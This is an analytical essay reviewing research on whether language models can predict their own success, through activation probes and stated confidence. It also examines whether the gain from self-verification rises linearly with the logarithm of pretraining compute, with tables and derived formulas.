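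The accuracies that Xiao and colleagues highlight for the question-only test, 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen, are not very informative by themselves. Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always expected Llama to succeed would have done just as well. But the researchers' other experiments also suggest a shared skill rather than self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models at once, with the answers visible, and it predicted each model's success better than a version trained only on that model's record, with an average gain of 0.041 in AUROC.

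The advantage may be missing because models tend to fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A model that predicted only its own success would therefore also seem good at predicting the other model's.

Ashuach and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). Each probe predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. On factual questions where the models disagreed, own activations worked better for all three models, but the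 gain in AUROC was only about 0.02 to 0.03 when averaged over layers. In maths there was no gain, and on GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, other models' activations often worked better.

That difference between subjects makes sense, because whether a model has stored an obscure fact depends on its particular training, while a long calculation is long for every model. The factual advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because the questions were selected so that any information in the other model's activations about its own success leads to the wrong prediction. The most useful result on scale comes from a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, whose own activations gave an advantage of 0.022 on TriviaQA, and of 0.015 and zero on two other sets of factual questions, HotpotQA and Mintaka. This is no more than the smaller models had, so there is no sign here that private knowledge of success grows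 with size, although testing one larger model can't rule it out.

Evidence about behaviour other than correctness is mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would show particular behaviours on evaluations. When they were given their measured histories, their predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same histories correlated at 0.28. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its other behaviour more than an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, even when that other model was stronger.

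### Reading the prediction from a model's activations

A probe leaves the model itself unchanged, so it can show whether ordinary processing of a question already produces information about success. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a particularly simple probe on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model wrote anything, and averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to get right and wrong. With these averages written as μ₁ and μ₀, the probe's direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀, and the score of a new question with activations h is

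score = (h − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2) · w / ‖w‖.

A positive score means the question falls on the same side as those the model answered correctly. The researchers learned the direction from TriviaQA and tested it on questions about which countries cities are in, the birth years of notable people and Olympic medals, as well as on simple arithmetic and GSM8K. They also asked each model to state its confidence before answering. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the probe, then that of the stated confidence.

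| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.59, 0.53 | 0.84, 0.52 | 0.60, 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80, 0.57 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.78, 0.62 | 0.58, 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.50 | 0.73, 0.50 | 0.68, 0.50 | 0.86, 0.62 | 0.53, 0.54 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73, 0.52 | 0.68, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.55 | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.58 |
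| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.74, 0.62 | 0.83, 0.61 | 0.88, 0.58 | 0.64, 0.56 | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83, 0.58 | 0.71, 0.59 | 0.88, 0.69 | 0.77, 0.67 | 0.84, 0.91 | 0.50, 0.60 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest and most consistent in the 70B model. Its probe averages 0.80 over the four factual sets, against 0.73 to 0.77 for the others, but most of that lead comes from the Olympic medals set. The 70B model ties with Mistral 7B on cities and comes fifth out of six on birth years. They also tested only one model of that size. Better support for an effect of scale may be that probes on the larger models needed fewer labelled questions to reach their best performance, which suggests that the information is easier to extract from those models.

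The probes were close to chance on GSM8K, and at chance in the 70B model (AUROC 0.50). The 70B model's activations may still contain information about success in maths, because both the probe's direction and the choice of layer came from trivia questions. With a layer chosen for GSM8K, the AUROC rises to 0.63. The models got only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems right, which suggests that they answered without writing out their working.

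A predictor given only a numerical summary of the question's text from an OpenAI model raises the same doubt about self-knowledge as the exchange experiments. Its stronger version beat the probe on TriviaQA for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. On the other factual sets the probe nearly always did better, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as evidence that it picks up a signal of the model's own competence. But the probe may equally have done better there because it uses a single direction, which is less likely to pick up quirks of the trivia questions. They also didn't test a predictor that used another language model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, that comparison showed little advantage for a model's own activations.

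Two studies by overlapping teams at Oxford suggest that what grows with size is largely a sense of difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to rank problems by difficulty. They fitted the rank correlation ρ between predicted and actual difficulty to

1 − ρ = C × N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters. For competition maths problems rated by how well human students did, α was 0.045, so a model with ten times as many parameters closes about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect ranking. For GSM8K problems rated by how well language models did, α was 0.020, and the same increase closes less than 5%. The problems differ as well as the ratings, however, and the GSM8K ratings describe language models in general, not the model with the probe.

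*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) removed both problems by comparing human difficulty with each model's own success rate on the same competition questions. Probes again predicted human difficulty much better, with a correlation of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.87 for the 7B version, compared with 0.64 for the model's own success rate at both sizes. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own record still predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so the activations contain information beyond human difficulty, but that information didn't increase between the two Qwen sizes.

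In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on activations from the prompt to predict what a model would do, such as which option it would choose after writing out its reasoning or whether it would decline to answer. The probes did consistently better on larger Llama 3 models, from 3B to 8B to 70B, but were near random at predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. A large model may settle on an answer early, in a way that probes can detect, without containing any sign that the answer is wrong.

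### Asking the model for its odds

The simplest way to test this is to ask a model for its chances of success before it tries a question. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks and asked each model for the probability that it would solve the task in a single attempt. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate.

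Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't. Within the Llama and GPT families, more capable models showed no trend towards better discrimination. Claude models did improve, and their overconfidence fell steadily, but they seem to have been catching up, since most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The study ranked models by their scores on other benchmarks, not by size or compute. Its newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

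In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine coding contracts in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure. They saw their results as they went. Most became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do, and all remained overconfident. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, still earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, which was the right proportion.

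This experiment can't distinguish self-knowledge from a sense of task difficulty. For nearly all the models, the contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so a model could predict its results perfectly by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general.

The third experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps to fix. Ten models could make up to 70 tool calls on each of 499 problems, and re-estimated their chance of success after every call. Only four of the ten, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than after the first call, although exploring the code and seeing attempts fail would be expected to improve the estimates.

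The Claude Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, because they quickly became confident on problems they went on to solve. But their confidence also rose slowly on problems they would fail, and by the later steps their AUROC was lower than at the start. Models trained to reason did no better than the others. For an agent working alone, how its confidence changes matters more than its initial estimate of success, because if it grows more confident as it works, it has no reason to stop.

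Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave four models descriptions of prediction tasks based on tables of data, such as medical or financial records, and asked how well they would do on each task as a whole. These ratings were a less reliable guide to a model's performance than the spread of its actual predictions on unlabelled rows. Models that were better at the tasks also tended to be better at anticipating their performance, but four models are weak evidence of a trend.

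### Why the methods could scale differently

A trained head, a probe and a stated percentage can all give a number between 0 and 1, but they depend on different abilities. Training a head adjusts the whole model using thousands of graded answers. If a larger model learns more from the same examples, its P(IK) will be more accurate than a smaller model's even if it started with no more self-knowledge. The exchange experiments fit this explanation, since a model could learn most of the skill from a record of which questions another model answered correctly.

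A linear probe applied before the answer begins can use only information that is already present and linearly separable. As models rely more on long reasoning, less of the outcome may be settled at that point. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that when they raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, their probe's AUROC on maths problems fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information was still there in a form the linear probe couldn't use.

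To state its odds of answering correctly, a model must also turn the information it has into a percentage. Llama 3.1 8B's activations separated the trivia questions it would get right from the others with an AUROC of 0.80, but its stated confidence did no better than chance. Pretraining does little to teach this step, because it trains a model to predict text that people wrote, which contains no record of how that particular model will perform. Post-training could teach it, and developers do post-training differently, which might explain why stated odds improved in the Claude family and not in the others. Barkan and colleagues did not test this.

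The tasks differ too. A trivia question often names the person or place the model has to know about, which gives a good clue to whether it will succeed. On a coding task, one slip can make a model fail even when the solution looked well within its ability. Measuring how much of the disagreement comes from the method would require comparing all three methods on the same questions within one family of models. The two Llama models in *No Answer Needed* come closest to this comparison. From 8B to 70B, the AUROC of stated confidence rose on all six sets of questions, while the probe's rose on three and fell on three. The coding results would suggest the opposite, but the smaller model's stated confidence was at chance on four of the six sets. The smaller model is also listed as plain Llama 3.1 and the larger as an Instruct model, so the improvement may come as much from learning to follow instructions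 as from size.

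## Does the gain from self-checking rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute?

Song and colleagues conjecture that the gain from self-checking rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, provided that one measures the gain relative to the room for improvement and asks for the check in a suitable form. In their published results, the gain grows with compute in every model family they tested. The evidence for a straight line is much weaker, because each family has only a few models and the steps between them are very uneven.

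### The gap and the relative gap for one question

Song and colleagues illustrate their measure with a math problem about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the right answer is $10. A model samples five answers, of which three are right, so its accuracy on this question is 60%. It then checks each answer, accepting two right answers and a wrong one that adds an invented $2 bonus, and rejecting the other two. Two of the three accepted answers are right, so accuracy after the check is 66.7%.

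The generation–verification gap for this question is 66.7 − 60 = 6.7 percentage points. Before the check, the model was 40 points short of a perfect score, so the relative gap is 6.7/40 = 16.7%. For a whole test, let a(x) be the share of all sampled answers to question x that are right, and k(x) the share of the kept answers that are right. Then

gap = average over all questions of [k(x) − a(x)],

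relative gap = average over all questions of [(k(x) − a(x)) / (1 − a(x))].

The reason for dividing is that the absolute gap would make a model with 99% accuracy look like a poor checker. Such a model can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

The relative gap divides the gain by the room for improvement on each question, then averages the results. Suppose checking raises accuracy from 20% to 30% on one question and from 90% to 95% on another. The relative gaps are 12.5% and 50%, which average 31%. A simple ratio of the average gain (7.5 points) to the average room for improvement (45 points) would be only 17%. For Qwen-1.5 72B, Song and colleagues' largest model in that family, the simple ratio is 9.7% and the published relative gap is 15.0%. Either the check removes a larger share of the mistakes on questions the model mostly gets right,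 or the average leaves out questions without any mistakes, for which the fraction is undefined. The relative gaps listed for one-word verdicts in the Qwen, Llama-2 and Yi families match the simple ratio almost exactly, so they seem to come from a different calculation, and comparing them with the relative gaps for reasoned scores is risky.

The relative gap also can't exceed 100%, but it can fall far below −100%. If filtering cuts accuracy on one question from 99% to 89%, the relative gap for that question is −1,000%, which alone lowers the model's average on a 1,320-question test by about 0.8 percentage points. A few questions that a model nearly always gets right can therefore change its score noticeably.

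### How the experiment worked

Song and colleagues tested 21 base models from the Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5 families on the GSM8K word problems. A second test used 5,000 harder problems from the MATH dataset and added the Qwen-2.5 family. On GSM8K, each model wrote 128 answers to every question, about 169,000 in total, and checked each answer once after seeing four worked examples.

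The clearest trend came from a form of checking in which the model wrote a justification of up to 50 words and then a score from 1 to 10. In the prompt, a 1 meant that the final answer was wrong or missing, and a 10 meant that both the answer and the derivation were right. For the main results, every answer with a score of at least 8 was kept.

Models tended to give their own answers high scores under this system, and 10 was the most common score for every model whose scores Song and colleagues plotted. The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing which ones worked best for most models, which requires knowing the right answers. That probably makes the gaps look a little larger, though every model had the same cut-off.

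A single check per answer is a noisy measurement because the model samples its verdict at random. To measure this noise, the researchers had the Qwen-1.5 models give 64 reasoned yes-or-no verdicts on each of eight answers to every question. The larger models gave most answers nearly the same verdict every time, so for them one check is a reasonable substitute for many. The smaller models' verdicts varied more, although averaging over so many answers removes much of that noise.

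### The results on GSM8K

The table combines the relative gaps with estimates of pretraining compute. For Qwen-1.5, Llama-2 and Llama-3, the compute figures come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which lists parameters and training tokens for 77 base models. For Qwen-2, they are based on the token counts for each model size in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

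| Model | Pretraining compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | Accuracy before checking | Relative gap, cut-off 8 | Relative gap, cut-off 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 7 | 11% | −0.13% | 0.04% |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 26 | 33% | 3.10% | 3.15% |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 58 | 50% | 6.92% | 8.12% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 168 | 53% | 5.50% | −0.35% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 336 | 64% | 8.00% | 9.02% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 768 | 70% | 8.40% | 8.49% |
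| Qwen-1.5 72B | 1,296 | 75% | 14.96% | 16.97% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 36 | 26% | 1.58% | 1.79% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 63 | 49% | 9.96% | 10.11% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 294 | 76% | 13.73% | 14.34% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 3,024 | 82% | 14.34% | 19.92% |
| Llama-2 7B | 84 | 12% | 0.39% | 0.37% |
| Llama-2 13B | 156 | 22% | 1.79% | 1.82% |
| Llama-2 70B | 840 | 48% | 12.22% | 12.07% |
| Llama-3 8B | 720 | 46% | 6.16% | 6.70% |
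| Llama-3 70B | 6,300 | 74% | 13.24% | 13.74% |

With a cut-off of 8, the largest model in every family has the largest relative gap and the smallest model has the smallest. This includes the two families missing from the table. Yi-1.5 goes from 6.6% at 6 billion parameters to 14.3% at 9 billion and 16.7% at 34 billion, and Llama-3.1 goes from 7.0% to 12.7%. The absolute gap shows no such trend. A rise in all six families is good evidence that the relative gap tends to grow with model size.

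The smallest models gain almost nothing. With the reasoned score, checking changes the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B by −0.01, 0.64 and 0.25 points. Song and colleagues conclude that such models cannot improve themselves, because checking requires some minimum ability to reason and follow instructions. They report the same for two older families, Pythia and OPT. But most of the gaps for Llama-2 7B and Qwen-2 0.5B in their table are positive, though often tiny, so they overstate the result when they claim that these models' gaps are zero or negative with nearly every form of checking.

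If there is a minimum amount of compute, it differs between model families. Llama-2 7B used more compute than Qwen-2 1.5B, yet their relative gaps are 0.4% and 10.0%. The families also differ at larger scales. Llama-3 8B, Qwen-1.5 32B and Llama-2 70B all used between 7 × 10²³ and 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, and their relative gaps are 6.2%, 8.4% and 12.2%. Song and colleagues anticipated at least part of this, and warn against expecting the same slope in every family. They conjecture a separate line for each family, so their conjecture can't predict a new model's relative gap from its compute alone.

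### How straight are the lines?

If the relative gap r rises linearly with the logarithm of compute C, then the gain per tenfold increase in compute,

(r₂ − r₁) / log₁₀(C₂/C₁),

should be about the same for every step within a family. Alibaba trained the three larger Qwen-2 models on 7 trillion tokens each, so compute rises in proportion to size among them. From 1.5B to 7B, compute grows by a factor of 4.7 and the relative gap by 3.77 points, which is 3.77/0.669 = 5.6 points per tenfold. From 7B to 72B, compute grows by a factor of 10.3 and the relative gap by only 0.61 points, or 0.6 points per tenfold. On these numbers, Qwen-2 has nearly stopped improving.

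With a cut-off of 9, Qwen-2's gain no longer levels off. It rises by 6.3 and 5.5 points per tenfold increase in compute over the same two steps, which is close to a straight line. A one-point change in the cut-off, on a ten-point scale, therefore determines whether the gain appears to level off or keep rising steadily.

The first step in Qwen-2 is far steeper, at 34 points per tenfold increase in compute. This is partly because Alibaba trained the 0.5B model on more tokens (12 trillion), so the 1.5B model used only 1.75 times as much compute despite having three times as many parameters. Alibaba got the extra tokens by relaxing its quality threshold for data. They raise the estimate of the 0.5B model's compute, but in Alibaba's tests they did not significantly improve the model.

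In Llama-2, by contrast, the gain from self-checking rises faster at larger scale, by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute between 7B and 13B and by 14 points between 13B and 70B. Three models are too few to establish a curve, but the results don't suggest a straight line.

Qwen-1.5 is the best test because its seven models span a 180-fold range of compute. A least-squares line through their relative gaps at cut-off 8 rises by 5.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. It accounts for 83% of the variance and misses individual models by up to 3 points. A line fitted to only the six smaller models predicts a relative gap of 10% for the 72B model, but the actual gap was 15%.

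The family is also an exception to the rule that the relative gap always rises with compute. The gap falls from 6.9% at 4B to 5.5% at 7B, even though the 7B model used almost three times as much compute. The published tables have no error bars, and a fall of 1.4 points could come from two questions of the kind described above, where filtering lowers accuracy that was nearly perfect. With a cut-off of 9, the fall is 8.5 points, and the 7B model's relative gap is slightly negative even though filtering still raises its accuracy by 0.7 points. This means filtering lowered accuracy mainly on questions the model usually got right. When the 7B model gave a reasoned yes-or-no verdict instead of a score, its relative gap was well above the 4B model's. The dip therefore probably reflects how the 7B model uses the top of the ten-point scale more than any weakness in spotting mistakes.

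### Other temperatures and harder problems

Song and colleagues repeated the Qwen-1.5 experiment on GSM8K at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, for both answering and checking. They again found an "almost linear" rise in the relative gap with the logarithm of compute. At a temperature of 1, the 14B model didn't fit this pattern. They think this was noise and expect that more samples would remove it, though they didn't test that. The improvement was smaller at 0.5, which they attribute to less varied answers.

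The trend appears at more than one temperature, but its slope may vary with temperature. If so, a line fitted at one temperature would not predict the gain from compute at another.

On MATH, Song and colleagues report that the relative gap also rises with compute under the reasoned score. They published these results only as graphs, so readers can't calculate the steps exactly. The gains look smaller than on GSM8K. The axis for Llama-2 is marked up to 4%, compared with a relative gap of 12.2% for the 70B model on GSM8K, and the axis for Qwen-2 is marked up to 7.5%. The gains were larger for Qwen-2.5, whose axis is marked up to 20%.

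The horizontal axis of the graph for Qwen-2.5 is labelled as the natural logarithm of compute in units of 10²¹ FLOPs, but its marks go up to 30. That would be about 10³⁴ FLOPs, far more than anyone has used to train a model. Another graph in the same paper places this family between about 4 and 8, which is plausible. This makes it hard to tell from the first graph whether the relationship is a straight line.

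### A line cannot continue for ever

No question can contribute more than 100% to the relative gap, because the accuracy of the kept answers can't exceed 100%. A straight line would eventually pass that limit, so the relationship can't stay linear indefinitely. The actual limit is lower, because no filter can help with questions on which every sampled answer is wrong. If these made up 10% of a test, even a perfect checker would reach a relative gap of only 90%.

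This argument has little bearing on today's models. At 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, Qwen-1.5 would need about 10¹⁶ times as much compute to get from 15% to 100%. Llama-2, which gained 11.8 points per tenfold increase between its smallest and largest models, would need more than 10⁷ times as much. Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, used only about 30 times as much compute as Qwen-1.5 72B. The 100% limit therefore doesn't determine whether the curve bends within a range of compute that developers might reach.

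Other measures of ability do show curves that level off. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from thousands of models on six benchmarks, including hard mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. Two of the researchers, Hanlin Zhang and Sham Kakade, had also worked on *Mind the Gap*. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below, and fitted it with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

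score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz)),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. The curve starts almost flat, becomes steeper and then levels off.

Zhang and colleagues tested the sigmoid by fitting it to one period's models and checking how well it bounded the next period's. Its average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve, 2.8 for a step function and 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. The extra flexibility didn't help. The comparison did not include a straight line, so it doesn't show that a sigmoid does better than one over a limited range. None of the six benchmarks measured self-checking, and the method describes the best post-trained models at each level of compute, whereas Song and colleagues measured individual base models.

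They did find, however, that a base model with more compute often scored lower than one with less, while the upper limit for post-trained models rose much more consistently. Dips like the one at Qwen-1.5 7B are therefore common when researchers plot base models' scores against compute, and may have nothing to do with checking.

Levelling off may also be temporary. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest level of MATH rose from 3% among the earliest models in their data to 94% among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge, it rose from 15% to only 52%. Better training methods can raise a limit that looks fixed within one generation of models, so a plateau in self-checking in the Qwen-2 family wouldn't imply one in later families.

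*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* combines benchmark scores into a few general measures of ability, which rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each model family. It then predicts performance on particular tasks by passing these measures through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. An underlying ability can therefore grow steadily while the score on any one test stays near its floor, rises, and then levels off near its ceiling. If checking works like this, the relative gap would look linear only in the middle of its range.

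The present data can't distinguish between these possibilities. A straight line and a sigmoid with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100% can both be drawn through the results for Qwen-1.5 1.8B and 72B at cut-off 8. Between those two models, the curves are never much more than 2 points apart, which is less than the scatter in the measurements. At ten times the compute of the 72B model, the line predicts a relative gap of 22% and the sigmoid predicts 32%. At a hundred times, the predictions are 29% and 57%. A sigmoid with a ceiling of about 15% would fit the Qwen-2 results at cut-off 8 and predict almost no further gain.

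A wider range of compute within one model family would help to decide between them. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted curves to the rate at which models solve GSM8K problems, and found that the parameters of its compute-based law stabilized only over the last 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of compute. The Qwen-1.5 family spans 2.3 orders of magnitude, and Llama-2 spans just one. Fits to such short ranges are likely to change when a larger model is added. GSM8K and MATH are also becoming too easy for this purpose.

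### Does a larger gain last through repeated training?

Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on their own filtered GSM8K answers for several rounds, using the reasoned yes-or-no verdict as the filter. The absolute gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. On MATH, it took around four rounds.

A larger model did not keep improving for longer. One likely cause is that the model becomes surer of the wrong answers that its check lets through. After training, the 7B model was more likely to be right in a single attempt, but less likely to produce at least one right answer in many attempts. This loss also occurred when the researchers used the 72B model as the checker, but not when they filtered with the true answers. Accuracy after training can overstate the benefit of checking. In the first round, the 7B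 and 14B models improved by more than their gaps allowed, because they had learned to put their final answers in the required format.

### Later studies

Song and colleagues call their analysis "primarily observational" and ask for a more extensive study of scaling. No later study seems to have repeated their fit of the relative gap against pretraining compute. The closest studies cover fewer model sizes, measure something else, and mostly use post-trained models, for which Song and colleagues had already found a less regular trend.

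The most favourable study is *FABSVer* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models of three sizes both to solve maths problems and to verify their own solutions. Larger models consistently scored higher on verification. Early in training, models of every size called nearly all their own answers correct, so their reward for verifying rose simply because more of the answers were right. Later, the 7B model's reward for verifying stayed closer to its reward for answering than the smaller models' did. *FABSVer* takes this as a sign that the 7B model had learned to check better in pretraining, but doesn't measure that skill before reinforcement learning in a way that would show the shape of a trend.

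*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea that self-improvement requires a minimum ability. A Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters failed to improve by revising its own answers, often changing right ones to wrong ones. Models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of their own feedback and came closer to the results of training with true answers. A 4B model improved at logic puzzles about two or three people who either always lie or always tell the truth, but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight people. The paper finds no clear consensus on whether larger or smaller models are better suited to self-improvement, and it cites other work in which models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters succeeded. The minimum may therefore depend on the task and the model family as well as on scale.

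*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight answers per question, filtered them and trained on the result. Even the smallest gained 3.2 points in maths, 4.4 in science and 2.1 in coding, and the gains did not rise steadily with model size. One explanation the researchers suggest is that all three models started from the same questions. These may be too hard for a weak model to answer or check well, while a strong model may already solve many of them. The gains are measured in absolute points after training, so they depend on how well each model checked its answers, how much room it had to improve and what else it learned from the training.

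The same difference in measures explains part of an apparent contradiction with Lu and colleagues. They found that self-verification helped little on any of their tasks, and their results suggest that it becomes less effective as models get stronger, whether through scale, post-training or higher accuracy. But they measure verifier gain as an absolute difference, so a stronger model could remove a larger share of its mistakes, as the relative gap suggests, and still gain fewer points.

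## How much of that rise is better judging, and how much is the way it is measured?

Part of the rise in the relative gap comes from larger models' higher accuracy and would appear even if they judged answers no better than small models do. A rough calculation from Song and colleagues' tables suggests that higher accuracy and better checking contribute similar amounts in most model families. Experiments in which models of different sizes check the same answers give firmer evidence that larger models judge better.

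The absolute gap shows no consistent trend with compute. For the four Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, with a cut-off of 8, it is 0.64, 2.78, 1.97 and 2.08 percentage points. Accuracy before checking climbs from 26% to 82% across the same models. Checking adds slightly less accuracy at 72B than at 1.5B, but the relative gap rises from 10.0% to 14.3% because the room for improvement shrinks from 51 points to 18. In Qwen-1.5, the absolute gap is 2.1 points at 4B, 2.5 at 72B and a little lower in between. Llama-2 is the clearest exception, as its absolute gap rises from 0.25 to 3.44 points.

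### What an unchanging checker would score

Song and colleagues don't make the following calculation, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose a share a of a model's answers to one question are right, and its check has a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of f. By the formula for precision given earlier, the share of accepted answers that are right is

k = at / (f + a(t − f)).

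Subtracting a gives the absolute gap,

k − a = a(1 − a)(t − f) / (f + a(t − f)),

and dividing by the room for improvement, 1 − a, gives the relative gap,

r = a(t − f) / (f + a(t − f)).

The relative gap still depends on accuracy, a. For any checker better than chance (t > f), the gap rises with a even if t and f stay fixed. The table shows this for a checker that always accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

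| Accuracy before checking | Accuracy of accepted answers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 points | 4.8% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 20.0% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 points | 28.6% |

At 10% accuracy, a model gives nine wrong answers for every right one, so most of the answers the checker accepts are still wrong. At 80% accuracy, the same checker removes more than a quarter of the remaining error. If these were three models of increasing size, a graph of the relative gap would rise steeply even though judging had not improved.

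The absolute gap rises with accuracy, peaks at an accuracy of 1/(1 + √(t/f)), and then falls. The peak is at 45% for this checker and below 50% for any checker better than chance. This fits the measurements fairly well. Llama-2's accuracy runs from 12% to 48%, where the formula predicts a rising gap, and Qwen-2's gap is largest for the model with 49% accuracy. Song and colleagues also found that the absolute gap did not correlate positively with accuracy across questions, a result that a rise followed by a fall would produce. They took it as a reason to prefer the relative gap.

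### Splitting the rise into accuracy and checking

The formula for the relative gap can be rearranged as

r / (1 − r) = a × (t/f − 1).

The last factor, which we can call the checker's edge, is how much more often the check accepts a right answer than a wrong one. It is 0.5 in the example above, because 90% is 50% higher than 60%. Growth in the left-hand side is therefore growth in accuracy multiplied by growth in the edge, so we can estimate how much each contributed.

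From Llama-3 8B to 70B, for instance, the relative gap rises from 6.2% to 13.2%, so r/(1 − r) grows by a factor of 2.3. Accuracy grew by a factor of 1.6, so the edge accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4. The next table repeats this calculation for all six families tested on GSM8K, leaving out Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, whose gaps are too small for a ratio to mean much. The last column uses a simpler version of the relative gap, the average gain divided by the average room for improvement.

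| Models compared | Growth in accuracy | Growth in the edge, from relative gaps | Growth in the edge, from absolute gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5, 1.8B to 72B | × 2.3 | × 2.4 | × 3.3 |
| Qwen-2, 1.5B to 72B | × 1.7 | × 0.9 | × 1.3 |
| Llama-2, 13B to 70B | × 2.2 | × 3.4 | × 2.5 |
| Llama-3, 8B to 70B | × 1.6 | × 1.4 | × 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | × 1.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.7 |
| Yi-1.5, 6B to 34B | × 1.3 | × 2.1 | × 2.1 |

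In five families, the edge grew on both estimates, about as much as accuracy did or more. Qwen-2 is the exception. Its edge more than tripled from 0.5B to 1.5B, but beyond 1.5B, higher accuracy alone could explain the whole rise in its relative gap.

### Where the calculation is weakest

The formula describes a single question, while the published figures are averages over 1,320 questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses filtering with the same three quantities but, more realistically, lets all of them vary between tasks. It also treats repeated checks of one answer as dependent on each other, so checking again won't reliably catch a mistake that the checker tends to miss.

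Averaging affects the gap most when a model always gets many questions right and always gets many others wrong. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always gets 40 right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its accuracy is 50%, but the checker in the example can improve accuracy only on those 20 questions, so the average absolute gap is 2 points instead of 10. The relative gap averages 6.7% if the 40 questions without mistakes are left out and 4% if they count as zero. If larger models answer more consistently, the table understates how much their edge grew.

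Song and colleagues also tried keeping only the top-scoring fifth of the answers to each question. This needs a different calculation, because t and f have to change with accuracy to keep the accepted share fixed. The relative gap still depends on accuracy. With perfect scores and 10% accuracy, the top fifth contains all the right answers and an equal number of wrong ones, so the relative gap is 44%. Once accuracy reaches 20%, the same perfect scores give a relative gap of 100%, because the top fifth contains only right answers.

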